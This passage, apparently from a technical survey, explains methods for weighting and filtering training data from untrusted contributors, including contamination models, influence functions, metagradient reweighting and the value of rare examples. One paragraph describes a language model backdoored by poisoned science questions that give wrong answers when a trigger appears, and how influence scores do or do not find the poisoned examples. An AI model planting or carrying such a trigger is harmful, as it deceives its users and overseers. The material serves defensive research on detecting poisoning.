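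A second experiment used images of animals, with one trusted group of 500 images and 59 untrusted groups. The researchers corrupted some or all of the untrusted groups in ways such as shuffling labels and blurring pictures. With 50 of the 59 groups corrupted, the method clearly beat training on the trusted group alone in 442 of 510 combinations of task and corruption, and roughly matched it in the other 68. With all 59 corrupted, it matched training on the trusted group alone every time, which no method that relies on a majority of good contributors could guarantee.

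The reviews of other products were honest, though. The method reduces their weight because they are less relevant to the product in question, which is sensible if the model has to serve only that product. For a model that should serve every patient, the same behaviour is a fault. The following calculation applies the discrepancy to the clinics, assuming that the available models can treat the rare disease separately from everything else:

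| Clinic | Trusted set without the disease | 5% of trusted set shows the disease | Trusted set of the disease only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, correct labels | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Hostile, reversed labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A careless clinic that saw only common diseases and reversed 30 per cent of its labels at random would have a discrepancy of just 0.3 from a trusted set of common diseases, so the unusual clinics would get less weight than the careless ones. Adding a few rare images to the trusted set hardly changes this, because the discrepancy is between whole collections. To separate the unusual clinics from the hostile ones, the server has to compare their images of the disease with trusted images of it.

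Discrepancies are also harder to use with large neural networks. A network that can memorise both datasets can be right on every trusted example and wrong on every one of a contributor's, so every contributor would have a discrepancy close to 1. Konstantinov and Lampert mostly avoid this problem by using simple linear classifiers on 25 or 100 features. They suggest that contributors with private data could calculate their own discrepancies, using secure hardware if necessary to ensure they do so correctly.

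### Pricing a vendor's data with Huber's model

A buyer who compares data vendors has much the same problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, give each vendor its own Huber model, with bad share εₖ and bad distribution Qₖ. They define the value of a vendor's data as minus its maximum mean discrepancy from P, the distribution that the buyer wants. This measure, d, is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages over a fixed class of smooth functions. Because the good part of the vendor's data cancels out, the value has a simple form:

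value of vendor k = −εₖ d(P, Qₖ)

A vendor with 10 per cent bad data at a distance of 0.5 from P has a value of −0.05, the same as a vendor with 50 per cent bad data at a distance of 0.1. The score can't distinguish a few extreme examples from many mild ones, and it doesn't measure intent. An unusual clinic's correct images also lower its value if P describes the ordinary clinics. In its basic form, the method does not use the pairing of inputs and labels, so the unusual and hostile clinics, which submit similar pictures with opposite labels, would get about the same score.

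Without a trusted set, Xu and colleagues use an equal mixture of all the vendors' data as the reference. They prove that this changes a vendor's value by at most ε̄ d(P, Q̄), where ε̄ is the average share of bad data and Q̄ is the combined distribution of that bad data, so the approximation is good when bad data are rare or differ little from good data. On a test that mixed two image collections, the correlation between a vendor's score and the accuracy of a model trained on its data was 0.76 with a clean reference and 0.56 with the mixture. For a competing method, class-wise Shapley, the correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.87 when the mixture replaced the clean set, meaning that it ranked the vendors in nearly reverse order.

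### The advantage of many examples per contributor

We can learn more from 1,000 examples if we know they came from the same contributor. Suppose 10 per cent of all patients have a certain condition, and an attacker controls 5 per cent of a pool of anonymous records. The attacker can raise the apparent share to 14.5 per cent by marking all its records with that condition. Suppose instead that the records arrive in batches of 1,000 from 100 clinics, five of them hostile. Nearly all honest clinics will report between 7 and 13 per cent, because the standard deviation for a batch that size is about one percentage point. If the hostile clinics stay within that range to avoid attention, they can raise the average by only 0.15 percentage points.

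Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, turned this observation into a theorem about estimating how often each of several categories occurs. With a share ε of hostile contributors and s examples from each contributor, the best achievable error is of the order

η + ε/√s

where η is the largest distance between an honest contributor's distribution and the target. Without batches, the error would be at least of the order of ε. Their algorithm was too slow for most uses, and they proved its guarantee only for ε below 1/900.

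*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) presents a fast method for cases where all honest contributors' data follow the same distribution. For a given set of categories, the method compares the frequency in each batch with the median frequency across all batches. A batch scores zero if the difference is within the expected random variation, and otherwise scores the square of the difference. The method then deletes batches at random, favouring those with high scores, until the total score is low enough. Each deleted batch has at least a 95 per cent chance of being hostile.

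The method provably tolerates up to 40 per cent hostile batches, and in simulations it did nearly as well as an estimator that was given the list of bad batches. But the error bound has a constant of 100, so with 5 per cent hostile batches it is tighter than the simple bound of ε only once each batch has about 30,000 examples.

Collecting more examples from each contributor reduces ε/√s but not η. For the clinics, ε/√s is about 0.0016. If honest clinics' distributions differ from the target by 0.1, the heterogeneity is about 60 times as large as the part that the attackers cause. The theorem allows for this heterogeneity because the honest clinics might all differ from the target in the same direction. The five unusual clinics differ from the rest by much more than 0.1, so a procedure that deletes outlying batches would probably delete them early. The 95 per cent guarantee wouldn't apply,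 because it assumes that honest batches come from one distribution.

### A few verified examples

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced semi-verified learning, which uses a small trusted set when most of the other data may be bad. It also covers list-decodable learning, where the algorithm has no trusted set and returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

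We can use the verified examples in a trusted set to select an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidates is proportional to the logarithm of m. In the clinic example, the two main candidates for the disputed disease are a model that calls it harmful and one that calls it harmless. If the right model is correct on 90 per cent of such images and the wrong one on 10 per cent, three verified images are enough to pick the right model 97 per cent of the time.

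The candidates still come mostly from the large untrusted pool, so the number of verified examples can be much smaller than the number of quantities to estimate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), though, earlier algorithms returned lists whose best answer was only roughly right, and that error carried over to the final estimate. The paper studies how accurate the list can be, partly in response to an open problem posed by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

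### A separate corruption rate for each example

After estimating the error rates, the server has to turn them into weights. The log-odds formula applies when several people vote on the same item. When people contribute different training items, the most complete theory comes from Chaudhuri and colleagues, who give each example i its own known corruption rate λᵢ in place of Huber's ε. Corrupt examples can take any values, and these may depend on the good examples.

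Suppose every value, good or bad, lies within a distance r of zero, as training gradients do if the server shortens any that are longer than r. The server wants to estimate the mean of P by a weighted average whose weights wᵢ sum to one. There are two sources of error:

- **Bias.** A corrupt example can be up to 2r away from the true mean on average. Example i is corrupt with probability λᵢ, so the total bias is at most 2r Σwᵢλᵢ.
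- **Variance.** Chance variation contributes at most 7r² Σwᵢ² + 16r² (Σwᵢλᵢ)². The second part is necessary because corrupt examples can be related to one another, in which case averaging does not cancel them out.

Adding the squared bias to the variance and rounding up gives

expected squared error ≤ 7r² [Σwᵢ² + 3(Σwᵢλᵢ)²]

If N examples share the weight equally, Σwᵢ² is 1/N, so it rewards using more data. The sum Σwᵢλᵢ, also written wᵀλ, is the share of the total weight that the server should expect to fall on corrupt examples. The weights that make the bracket smallest are

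wᵢ = (β − 3(wᵀλ)λᵢ)₊

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero, and β is the number that makes the weights sum to one. The weight falls in a straight line as the corruption rate rises, then stays at zero. Since wᵀλ depends on the weights themselves, the algorithm sorts the examples from cleanest to dirtiest and admits them one at a time. It stops when the next rate is at least (1 + 3Σλ²)/(3Σλ), with both sums taken over the examples already admitted. After 100 examples with λ = 0.02, this limit is 0.187.

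This weight depends on the contributor's estimated error rate, whereas Huber's depends on how far a value is from the others. A reliable clinic's surprising images therefore keep their full weight, and an unreliable clinic's images lose some even when they look ordinary. This helps unusual contributors if the server has estimated their error rates correctly.

### Why a simple cut-off is almost as good

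Instead of calculating graded weights, the server could keep every example whose corruption rate is at most t, weight those equally and drop the rest. If N(t) examples qualify, the squared error is at most a constant times r² multiplied by

1/N(t) + t²

and the server can choose the t that makes this smallest. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that no method whatsoever can improve on the result by more than a constant factor.

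Their proof uses the same idea as the earlier example of two Gaussians that contamination makes identical, but with two coins that land heads with probability ½ − δ and ½ + δ. An adversary who can corrupt a share 2δ/(1 + 2δ) of the tosses, about 9 per cent when δ = 0.05, can make either coin look fair. Any toss with a higher corruption rate could then carry no information about which coin it came from, whatever weight the server gives it. Only the cleaner tosses help, and if there are too few of them, random variation hides the difference between the coins.

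If 100 examples have λ = 0.02 and 900 have λ = 0.3, keeping only the cleaner 100 gives an error of 1/100 + 0.02² = 0.0104, while keeping all 1,000 gives 1/1,000 + 0.3² = 0.091, nearly nine times as much. If the 900 had λ = 0.05, keeping everything would give 0.0035, about a third of the error from the 100 alone. The two options give equal error when the larger group's λ is about 0.097. These figures leave out r² and constant factors, so they are useful for comparing options but not for predicting actual errors.

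Graded weights can still help a little. The next table shows the bracketed term of the full bound, Σwᵢ² + 3(wᵀλ)², for the same two groups. Its numbers differ somewhat from those above because this term includes the factor of 3 and uses the average corruption rate instead of the highest.

| Rate in the 900 | Keep only the 100 | Equal weights for all | Best weights | Weight of a cleaner example relative to a dirtier one |
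|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0112 | 0.0076 | 0.0063 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.0112 | 0.0264 | 0.0103 | 43 to 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.0112 | 0.2230 | 0.0112 | The 900 get zero |

Compared with the better of the two simple options, the best weights reduce the bound by about 17 per cent in the first row and 8 per cent in the second. In simulations with 10,000 examples, Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise found only a marginal improvement over the cut-off for bounded data, and no clear improvement for data from a normal distribution.

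The server's estimates of the corruption rates don't have to be exact either. The guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if they are too low by no more than a fixed factor. If every estimate is half the true rate, the t² term can be four times as large as the server calculates. A modest number of check questions may therefore be enough to set a cut-off, even though it would be too few to rank the best contributors.

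Noisy data become more valuable when there are many quantities to estimate. For a d-dimensional Gaussian mean or a linear regression with d coefficients, the bound is proportional to d/N(t) + t². In ten dimensions, this expression equals 0.1004 for the 100 cleaner examples alone and 0.1000 for all 1,000, so a corruption rate of 0.3 is about the highest that justifies keeping the larger group. This bound may be pessimistic. The lower limit Chaudhuri and colleagues proved is smaller by a factor of √d, and in the semi-verified case other methods achieve errors that do not grow with d.

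In the model, each example is corrupt or clean independently of the others, which is a poor fit for hostile contributors. A clinic that mislabels 5 per cent of its images is reasonably close to this assumption, but a clinic with a 5 per cent chance of being hostile is not, because all 1,000 of its images may be bad at once. The average damage is the same, but the second clinic usually does no harm and occasionally does a great deal.

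### A rare group below the cut-off

Like Huber's model, the cut-off theorem assumes that all clean examples come from one distribution P. Dropping 900 noisy examples makes sense in the earlier case because the 100 cleaner ones contain the same information. But the 100 can't replace any of the 900 that are the only images of a rare disease.

Suppose 40 of the 900 examples with λ = 0.3 show the rare disease, and none of the 100 cleaner ones do. The cut-off for the whole collection removes all 40. If the server keeps them, the same formula applied to the rare group alone gives an error of 1/40 + 0.3² = 0.115. This is much larger than 0.0104, but without the 40 examples the server has no data on the disease, and the worst-case error is on the order of 1 on the same scale. Chaudhuri and colleagues do not consider this case, and these figures are an illustration of their formula applied to one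 group at a time.

In the group calculation, nine verified images of the disease with λ = 0.02 would give 1/9 + 0.02² = 0.112, slightly better than all 40 noisy ones. Paying a specialist to check a handful of rare images may therefore help more than any refinement of the weights, and the same images could serve as check questions or as a trusted set for that disease.

A server could therefore set a separate cut-off for each group and decide separately how much each group counts in the total. To do this, it has to know which examples belong to the rare group. It can't rely on contributors' reports alone, because a hostile clinic could avoid a strict cut-off by claiming to treat rare diseases.

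## Scoring single examples by their influence on the trained model

A contributor's error rate is an average, so it can't show which of a sloppy clinic's images are good. The server can score each example by its influence, the estimated effect on the trained model of giving that example slightly more weight. Computing these scores doesn't require repeated labels or a record of the contributor's past, but someone has to choose what the model should be good at, and that choice can easily leave out a rare disease.

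### Deriving the score

Hampel's influence function gives the effect of contamination on a simple estimate such as a mean. For a trained model, the estimate is the whole list of parameters, written here as θ because w now stands for weights. The average loss over n examples is R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ). Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, work out the effect of a single example z roughly like this:

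1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero, so ∇R = 0.
2. If z gets a small extra weight t, training minimises R(θ) + tℓ(z, θ) instead. At the new minimum, ∇R + t∇ℓ(z) = 0.
3. Let Δ be the move from the old minimum to the new one. For a small move, ∇R changes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. Hence HΔ + t∇ℓ(z) ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −tH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).
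4. Let L be the loss on a target set, a trusted set that represents what the model should do well. The move changes L by about ∇L(target)ᵀΔ.

Dividing that change by t gives the score:

influence of z = −∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Training example z is helpful if its influence is negative, because extra weight on z then lowers the target loss, and harmful if its influence is positive. Some papers reverse the sign. Removing z is the same as setting t to −1/n, so the predicted change in the target loss is −1/n times the influence.

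The Hessian describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The loss curves steeply in directions that thousands of examples constrain, so one more example can hardly move the minimum along them. A single example can move it a long way in directions that few examples constrain, because the loss there is nearly flat. Rare examples therefore tend to have a large influence, whether they are good or bad.

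Koh and Liang's hospital example shows how influence scores can mislead. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those errors, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The scores marked the three who had returned as strongly harmful, although their records were correct. The model erred because the other 20 children were missing, and deleting these three as well would have left only one child in the training data.

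Statisticians had used similar formulas since the 1970s to find the points that most affected a regression, often with very small datasets, such as one Koh and Liang mention with 24 points and 10 parameters. In machine learning the obstacle was H, which has p² entries for a model with p parameters and takes about p³ operations to invert. Koh and Liang avoided building H by using software that multiplies it by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. Repeated multiplications give a good approximation of H⁻¹∇L(target). After computing that vector once, the server needs only one dot product per training example.

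For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, the predicted effects of removing examples closely matched the effects of retraining without them. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86.

### Influence on a target and on itself

The size of an example's self-influence, ∇ℓ(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z), estimates how much worse the model would do on the example z if z were missing from the training data. The server can calculate it without a trusted set. Koh and Liang reversed 10 per cent of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails and simulated a reviewer who checked the emails with the highest self-influence first. This reviewer repaired the data faster than one who started with the highest losses. Rare correct examples can also have high self-influence, so the reviewer's check is important.

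The nine blood tests (9, 10, 10, 11, 10, 9, 11, 10 and 50) show the difference between the two kinds of score. With a loss of ½(x − θ)² for each result x, the trained θ is the mean, 14.44. The gradient for x is 14.44 − x and H is 1.

| Training value | Self-influence | Influence on a trusted result of 10 | Influence on a trusted result of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8 | −19.8 (helpful) | 158 (harmful) |
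| 50 | 1,264 | 158 (harmful) | −1,264 (helpful) |

Self-influence picks out the result of 50 as unusual but can't show whether it is wrong. Target influence scores it as helpful or harmful, but that score reverses when the target changes. If the trusted patient used as the target has the rare disorder, the ordinary results score as harmful instead.

### Correcting for the example's own weight

The derivation also predicts how far the mean moves when the server removes the 50. Setting t to −1/9 gives a predicted move of (14.44 − 50)/9 = −3.95, but the mean actually falls to 10, a move of −4.44. The prediction is too small because H describes the curvature with all nine results present, and removing one result also removes a ninth of the curvature. Dividing the predicted move by 1 − 1/9 corrects for this and gives the actual move of −4.44.

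*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) makes the same correction for trained models. For logistic regression and related models, it divides each example's effect on the parameters by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the example's leverage, its share of the total curvature in its own direction. In the blood tests, every result has a leverage of 1/9. An image that resembles thousands of others has a leverage close to zero, so the correction hardly matters. A rare image may have a leverage of 0.9, so plain influence gives only a tenth of the corrected figure.

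Rubinstein and Hopkins predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the rescaled effects of its members. They tested this on logistic regressions that classified images, text or audio, some of them using features from a neural network. They removed 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training examples and refitted the models. Plain influence usually underestimated the resulting change, while the rescaled version stayed close to it. The difference between the two estimates was greatest when the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples.

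The correction helps much less for groups of near-duplicates. Suppose a single parameter governs the rare disease, with 5,000 images from the unusual clinics favouring a value of +1 and 5,000 from the hostile clinics favouring −1. With a squared loss, the trained value is 0. Removing the hostile images would move it to 1, but influence predicts a move of only 0.5 because it ignores the fact that removing them also halves the curvature. Rescaling changes the prediction by only one part in 10,000, since each image has a leverage of 1/10,000. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee assumes that the gradients of different examples point in nearly unrelated directions, and repeated copies of an attack violate that assumption.

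### Accuracy in large networks

For a large network, the formula is only a rough guide. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and with a billion parameters H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers have developed several cheaper substitutes:

- Gradient similarity replaces H with the identity matrix, so the score is simply the product of two gradients.
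- TracIn adds up such products over several saved stages of training.
- TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, often to about a thousand numbers, and replaces H with a small matrix built from the compressed gradients.
- K-FAC, and a refinement called EK-FAC, approximate H one layer at a time using much smaller matrices.

The linear datamodeling score is a common test of how accurate influence scores are. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, using 100 training runs that each kept half of the data. For each run, the test adds up the examples' scores to predict the loss, then measures how well the predictions rank the actual losses. But if the halves are random, each keeps about half of any sizeable rare group, so the test can barely detect errors in predicting the effect of removing the whole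 group.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct check in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences had learned the construction or fact, the sentences should have been among its most influential examples.

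For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself" the best method reached only 30 per cent, and for facts at most 35 per cent. Many of the other high-scoring examples were still relevant, since a sentence that mentions only Paris, for example, may help a model learn that Paris is in France. These results are reassuring about the average score, but they are a poor basis for blaming any one example.

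Influence scores become less accurate when many training documents contain the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time, and EK-FAC 70 per cent. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10 per cent of those documents, and EK-FAC 45 per cent. An attacker who plants 250 similar documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would produce this kind of repetition.

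Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the choice of loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, so it is close to zero for tokens the model has learned well, which may be the ones that carry the fact. Measuring log-odds instead removes this factor, and averaging only the highest token scores in a document keeps irrelevant tokens from diluting its score. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset.

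### Scores that answer different questions

Two scores can disagree even if both are exact. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes each score by the behaviour it measures, the change to the data, and how the model responds to that change. The table gives the last two for each score and adds Data Shapley.

| Score | Change to the data | How the model responds |
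|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One extra copy of the example | It takes one training step |
| TracIn | Extra weight on the example | The effects of many steps add up |
| Influence | A tiny extra weight | It settles at a nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Removal of the example | It retrains without the example |
| Data Shapley | Addition to every possible subset of the other examples | It retrains for each subset, and the score averages the gains |

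Data Shapley can give credit to redundant examples that the other scores miss. Suppose either of two near-identical images is enough to teach the model to recognize a disease, which raises its accuracy by 10 points. Removing one alone changes nothing, so each gets a leave-one-out score of zero. Data Shapley gives each 5 points, because each is added to the training set before the other in half of the possible orders. But computing exact scores requires training on every subset, and n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) note in *KAIROS* that averaging over many retraining runs is not feasible for web-scale data.

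Li and colleagues computed several of the other scores exactly for a simple classifier of clothing images. Ranking examples by the effect of giving each one a tiny extra weight and then fully readjusting the model had almost no correlation with ranking them by the effect of a single training step. A server may therefore need different scores for deciding what to delete and for adjusting weights during training.

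The rankings also depend on which of the network's outputs is measured. In a test with 45,000 photographs, 20 per cent of them mislabelled, Li and colleagues ranked the images by their estimated harm to the network's performance on 5,000 trusted ones. Of the tenth that TracIn ranked most harmful, 54 per cent were mislabelled when it used the loss on the trusted images, and 83 per cent when it used the network's raw output for the correct class. Deleting that tenth raised the network's test accuracy by 1.1 points with the loss and by 3.2 points with the raw output. Switching from the loss to the raw output made Koh and Liang's method worse, however, so neither measure suits every method.

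### Deleting examples or adjusting their weights

The simplest way to use the scores is to delete the most harmful examples and retrain, but influence estimates the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, and deleting a tenth of the data is a large change. Yang, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation*, point out that an example that harms the original model may no longer be harmful once others are deleted. They recalculate scores for each batch during training and skip the examples with harmful scores. On one language task, this used 34,301 of 67,349 examples per pass and raised accuracy from 89.9 to 90.5 per cent.

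Deletion can also reduce variety. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) found that simple selection by influence produced many near-identical moments from robot demonstrations and left out other useful movements. To fix this, they scored each moment by its best match in the target set instead of its average match, and then kept or dropped whole demonstrations.

Using the best match would help the clinics' rare images. Suppose 5 per cent of the target set shows the disease. A correct image that matches those cases perfectly and has no relation to the rest would get an average of 0.05 but a best match of 1. A hostile image with the opposite label would get an average of −0.05 and a best match of 0. The best-match score would separate the two, but it would rank the hostile image as irrelevant instead of harmful.

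Some evidence suggests that changing the weights of examples has very little effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting the behaviour of declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They selected the most helpful or most harmful 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples and either deleted them or doubled their weight. The effects were inconsistent, sometimes in the wrong direction, and no more reliable than those of changing random examples. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had a much stronger effect and worked in both directions. For the clinics, the equivalent would be to relabel influential images, which also requires someone who knows the right label.

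### Learning weights through the training run

The most successful recent use of continuous weights involves recalculating them many times. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a weight of one for every example, train the model, and measure its loss on a target set. They then calculate the metagradient, the derivative of that final loss with respect to every weight, by differentiating through the training steps themselves. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the target loss, with zero as the minimum:

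wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − η × metagradientᵢ)

The model is then trained again with the new weights. For a model that reaches its minimum, the first metagradient equals the influence divided by n. In the blood tests, with a trusted result of 10, the metagradient is 158/9 = 17.6 for the 50 and −19.8/9 = −2.2 for each 10. The weight of the 50 therefore falls and the weights of the 10s rise. This changes the mean, and the next metagradient is based on the new mean, whereas a single round of influence scores would still be based on the old one.

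Differentiating through a whole run takes a lot of compute, so Driss and colleagues usually divide it into segments, each typically 5 to 10 per cent of the run, and update the weights after every segment.

They applied this to reward models, which learn from preference judgments to give better answers higher scores. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ converts their difference into a probability. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693. They trained the models on 155,577 human preference pairs from Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. For some experiments they added up to 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

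There were two target domains, each with separate examples for setting the weights and for testing:

- The Expert set contains Arena judgments on sophisticated, specialised questions, with 3,000 pairs for setting weights and 547 for testing.
- The STEM set covers mathematics, science and coding, with 6,796 pairs for each purpose. Its labels come from annotators with relevant qualifications or from checks of mathematical correctness.

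In the main comparison, a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on all the human pairs, with STEM as the target. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, about 15 per cent lower than equal weights. TRAK, the best selection method, reached 0.619 by keeping the top 90 per cent of pairs. Influence functions reached 0.627 and TracIn 0.643, also at 90 per cent. Learned weights also had the lowest loss on the other three training pools, by 0.025 to 0.033.

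When the selection methods kept only the top 10 per cent of pairs, the models' losses rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. Among the pairs that TracIn kept, people had preferred the shorter answer 81 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the full collection. Driss and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to judge answers by length. Keeping only the examples most useful for the target can create a bias that the original data didn't have.

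An experiment separate from the comparison with TRAK adapted the model to STEM questions. The reported figure fell from 0.6631 with equal weights to 0.5572 with learned weights.

Driss and colleagues tested for bad contributors by mixing the 10,000 flagged pairs with between 10,000 and 100,000 human pairs, using Expert as the target. With equal weights, the flagged pairs did the most harm when they made up a large share of the data. Learned weights restored performance in almost every mixture, and the flagged pairs' weights drifted down even though the method never saw the flags. In some of the larger mixtures, the weights began to overfit, so the loss on the target examples kept falling while the test loss stopped improving or rose.

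Driss and colleagues also reused the weights they had learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, unchanged, to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which did better than with equal weights. A simple formula with 4,609 adjustable numbers also worked. It calculates a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text, so it can weight pairs that arrive later, and a server wouldn't have to repeat the whole process for each new contribution.

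Several earlier methods set weights by looking only one training step ahead. When Driss and colleagues shortened the segments to about that length, performance became much worse, and they think this may partly explain why some previous studies found little benefit from reweighting. A single step shows only an example's immediate effect. An image of an unfamiliar disease may do little until the model has seen others like it, so a short horizon could undervalue rare examples in particular, though the experiments did not examine this.

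These results contradict those of Luo and colleagues less directly than they appear to. Luo and colleagues scored the examples once and gave a small selection the same new weight, while Driss and colleagues adjusted every weight repeatedly. Their method needed 58 GPU-hours on a pool of 77,000 pairs before it offered a better trade-off between compute and loss than the alternatives. The tasks also differed, so it is too early to expect similar gains elsewhere.

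### What the target set leaves out

A low weight in these experiments means that an example did not help with the target, and even a correct example from an honest contributor can get one. Driss and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which every training label is correct. They prove that training on the right subset, with less than half the data, still beats training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set. The score also doesn't depend on intent, so a careless clinic and a hostile one that submit the same photograph with the same wrong label get the same score.

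In the example with one parameter for the rare disease, suppose correctly labelled images of that disease make up a share q of the target set. At the balanced starting point, each image from an unusual clinic has an influence of −q and each hostile image has an influence of +q. If q is zero, both scores are zero, however many images the clinics send. Continuous weights would then stay at one in this simple case, so the attack would remain. A rule that keeps only the top-scoring images might delete both groups.

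Other methods can be even worse for a group that the reference set omits. Zhu and colleagues score an example by its similarity to a clean reference set minus its similarity to the training data. They prove that, with a suitable measure of similarity, examples get negative scores wherever the training data are denser than the reference set. If the reference set contains no images of the disease, correctly labelled images of it would therefore get negative scores. The method checks for wrong labels separately, but this check can rely on a classifier trained on the same reference set, and therefore on no images of the disease.

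A hidden backdoor is hard to measure for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a language model on science questions, some of which taught it to give a wrong answer only when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. When TracIn scored examples by their influence on the model's final answer, removing the top-ranked tenth cut the attack's success rate from 81 per cent to about 5 per cent. TracIn was no better than chance at finding the poisoned examples when it scored influence on the explanation instead. An ordinary target set without the trigger would not show the faulty answer.

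For the clinics, the target set should include verified images of every disease the model has to recognise, from each kind of patient and camera it will encounter. A random sample is not enough, because a disease that appears in one image in 1,000 will be missing from 61 per cent of random target sets of 500 images. Specialists outside the hundred clinics should label the images, because if a hostile clinic reversed the labels for a disease, every score for that disease would change sign.

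The server should also average the loss within each disease before averaging across diseases. With 20 diseases, the rare one then accounts for 5 per cent of the target loss instead of 0.1 per cent, and the scores of its images become about 50 times as large. Alternatively, the server could choose weights that reduce the loss for the disease on which the model performs worst. Metagradients work with any differentiable measure of the finished model. Driss and colleagues used them to improve a model's ranking of chatbots, but did not test a worst-group target.

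The target set can be fairly small. Driss and colleagues had a fixed number of STEM pairs and got the best results by using 250 to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training. But a few images of a rare disease are easy to overfit, so the server needs other verified images of the same disease to decide when to stop and to test the result. Contributors shouldn't see any of these images, since anyone who knows the target can design data to score well on it.

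Even a careful target set covers only the diseases somebody thought to include. If a clinic sends a cluster of images unlike anything in the set, a specialist should check a few of them before the server reduces their weight based on their influence scores.

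## Telling rare examples from wrong ones

High loss, a large gradient and high self-influence are reasons to doubt an example. A clinic's only photograph of an unusual case often has all three, and so does a photograph with the wrong label. Before discarding either, a server needs an estimate of how valuable the correctly labeled photograph is for training, and further evidence to tell the two apart.

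### What a single example is worth

The same disease looks different depending on the body part and the patient's age and skin. A few combinations of these factors account for most photographs, while thousands of others, known as the long tail of the data, appear only once or twice.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring rare examples. It models the data as many subpopulations, each with its own label. The learner isn't given the subpopulations' frequencies in advance, and it can't predict a subpopulation's label well until it has trained on at least one example from it.

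Suppose a dataset of n examples contains exactly one from a certain subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, learning the label makes the model right on roughly one more future case in n. If it is far rarer than that, learning the label gains almost nothing. A single example can't show which is true, so its expected value depends on the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once:

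τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency, and E is the average over the frequencies that subpopulations can have. Feldman proved that each such example the model gets wrong adds at least τ to its expected error relative to the best possible learner.

Suppose some subpopulations have a frequency of 1/n, and 100 times as many have a frequency of 1/(100n). Each of the more common ones has a 37 per cent chance of appearing exactly once, and each of the rarer ones has a 1 per cent chance. About 27 per cent of the single examples therefore come from the more common kind, and τ is 0.28/n. Nearly three-quarters of the single examples come from the rarer kind and are practically useless, but a learner that ignores all single examples still increases its error by an average of 0.28/n for each.

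Feldman also gives figures for the Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed distribution in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A model that does not fit these single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than necessary, when the best possible error rate is about 15 per cent.

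These figures assume that the labels are correct. If some may be wrong, the benefit of learning a rare example shrinks in proportion to how much more likely its given label is to be right than any other, measured as the difference between the two probabilities. With two possible labels and a 70 per cent chance that the given one is right, the difference is 0.4, so the example is still worth learning. For a common kind of image, however, thousands of similar images show what the right label is, and fitting a wrong one can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors may make a model worse if there are many of them, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

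### Removing the examples that a network memorised

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They measured how far a network memorises an example by the difference between two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on the example after training without it)

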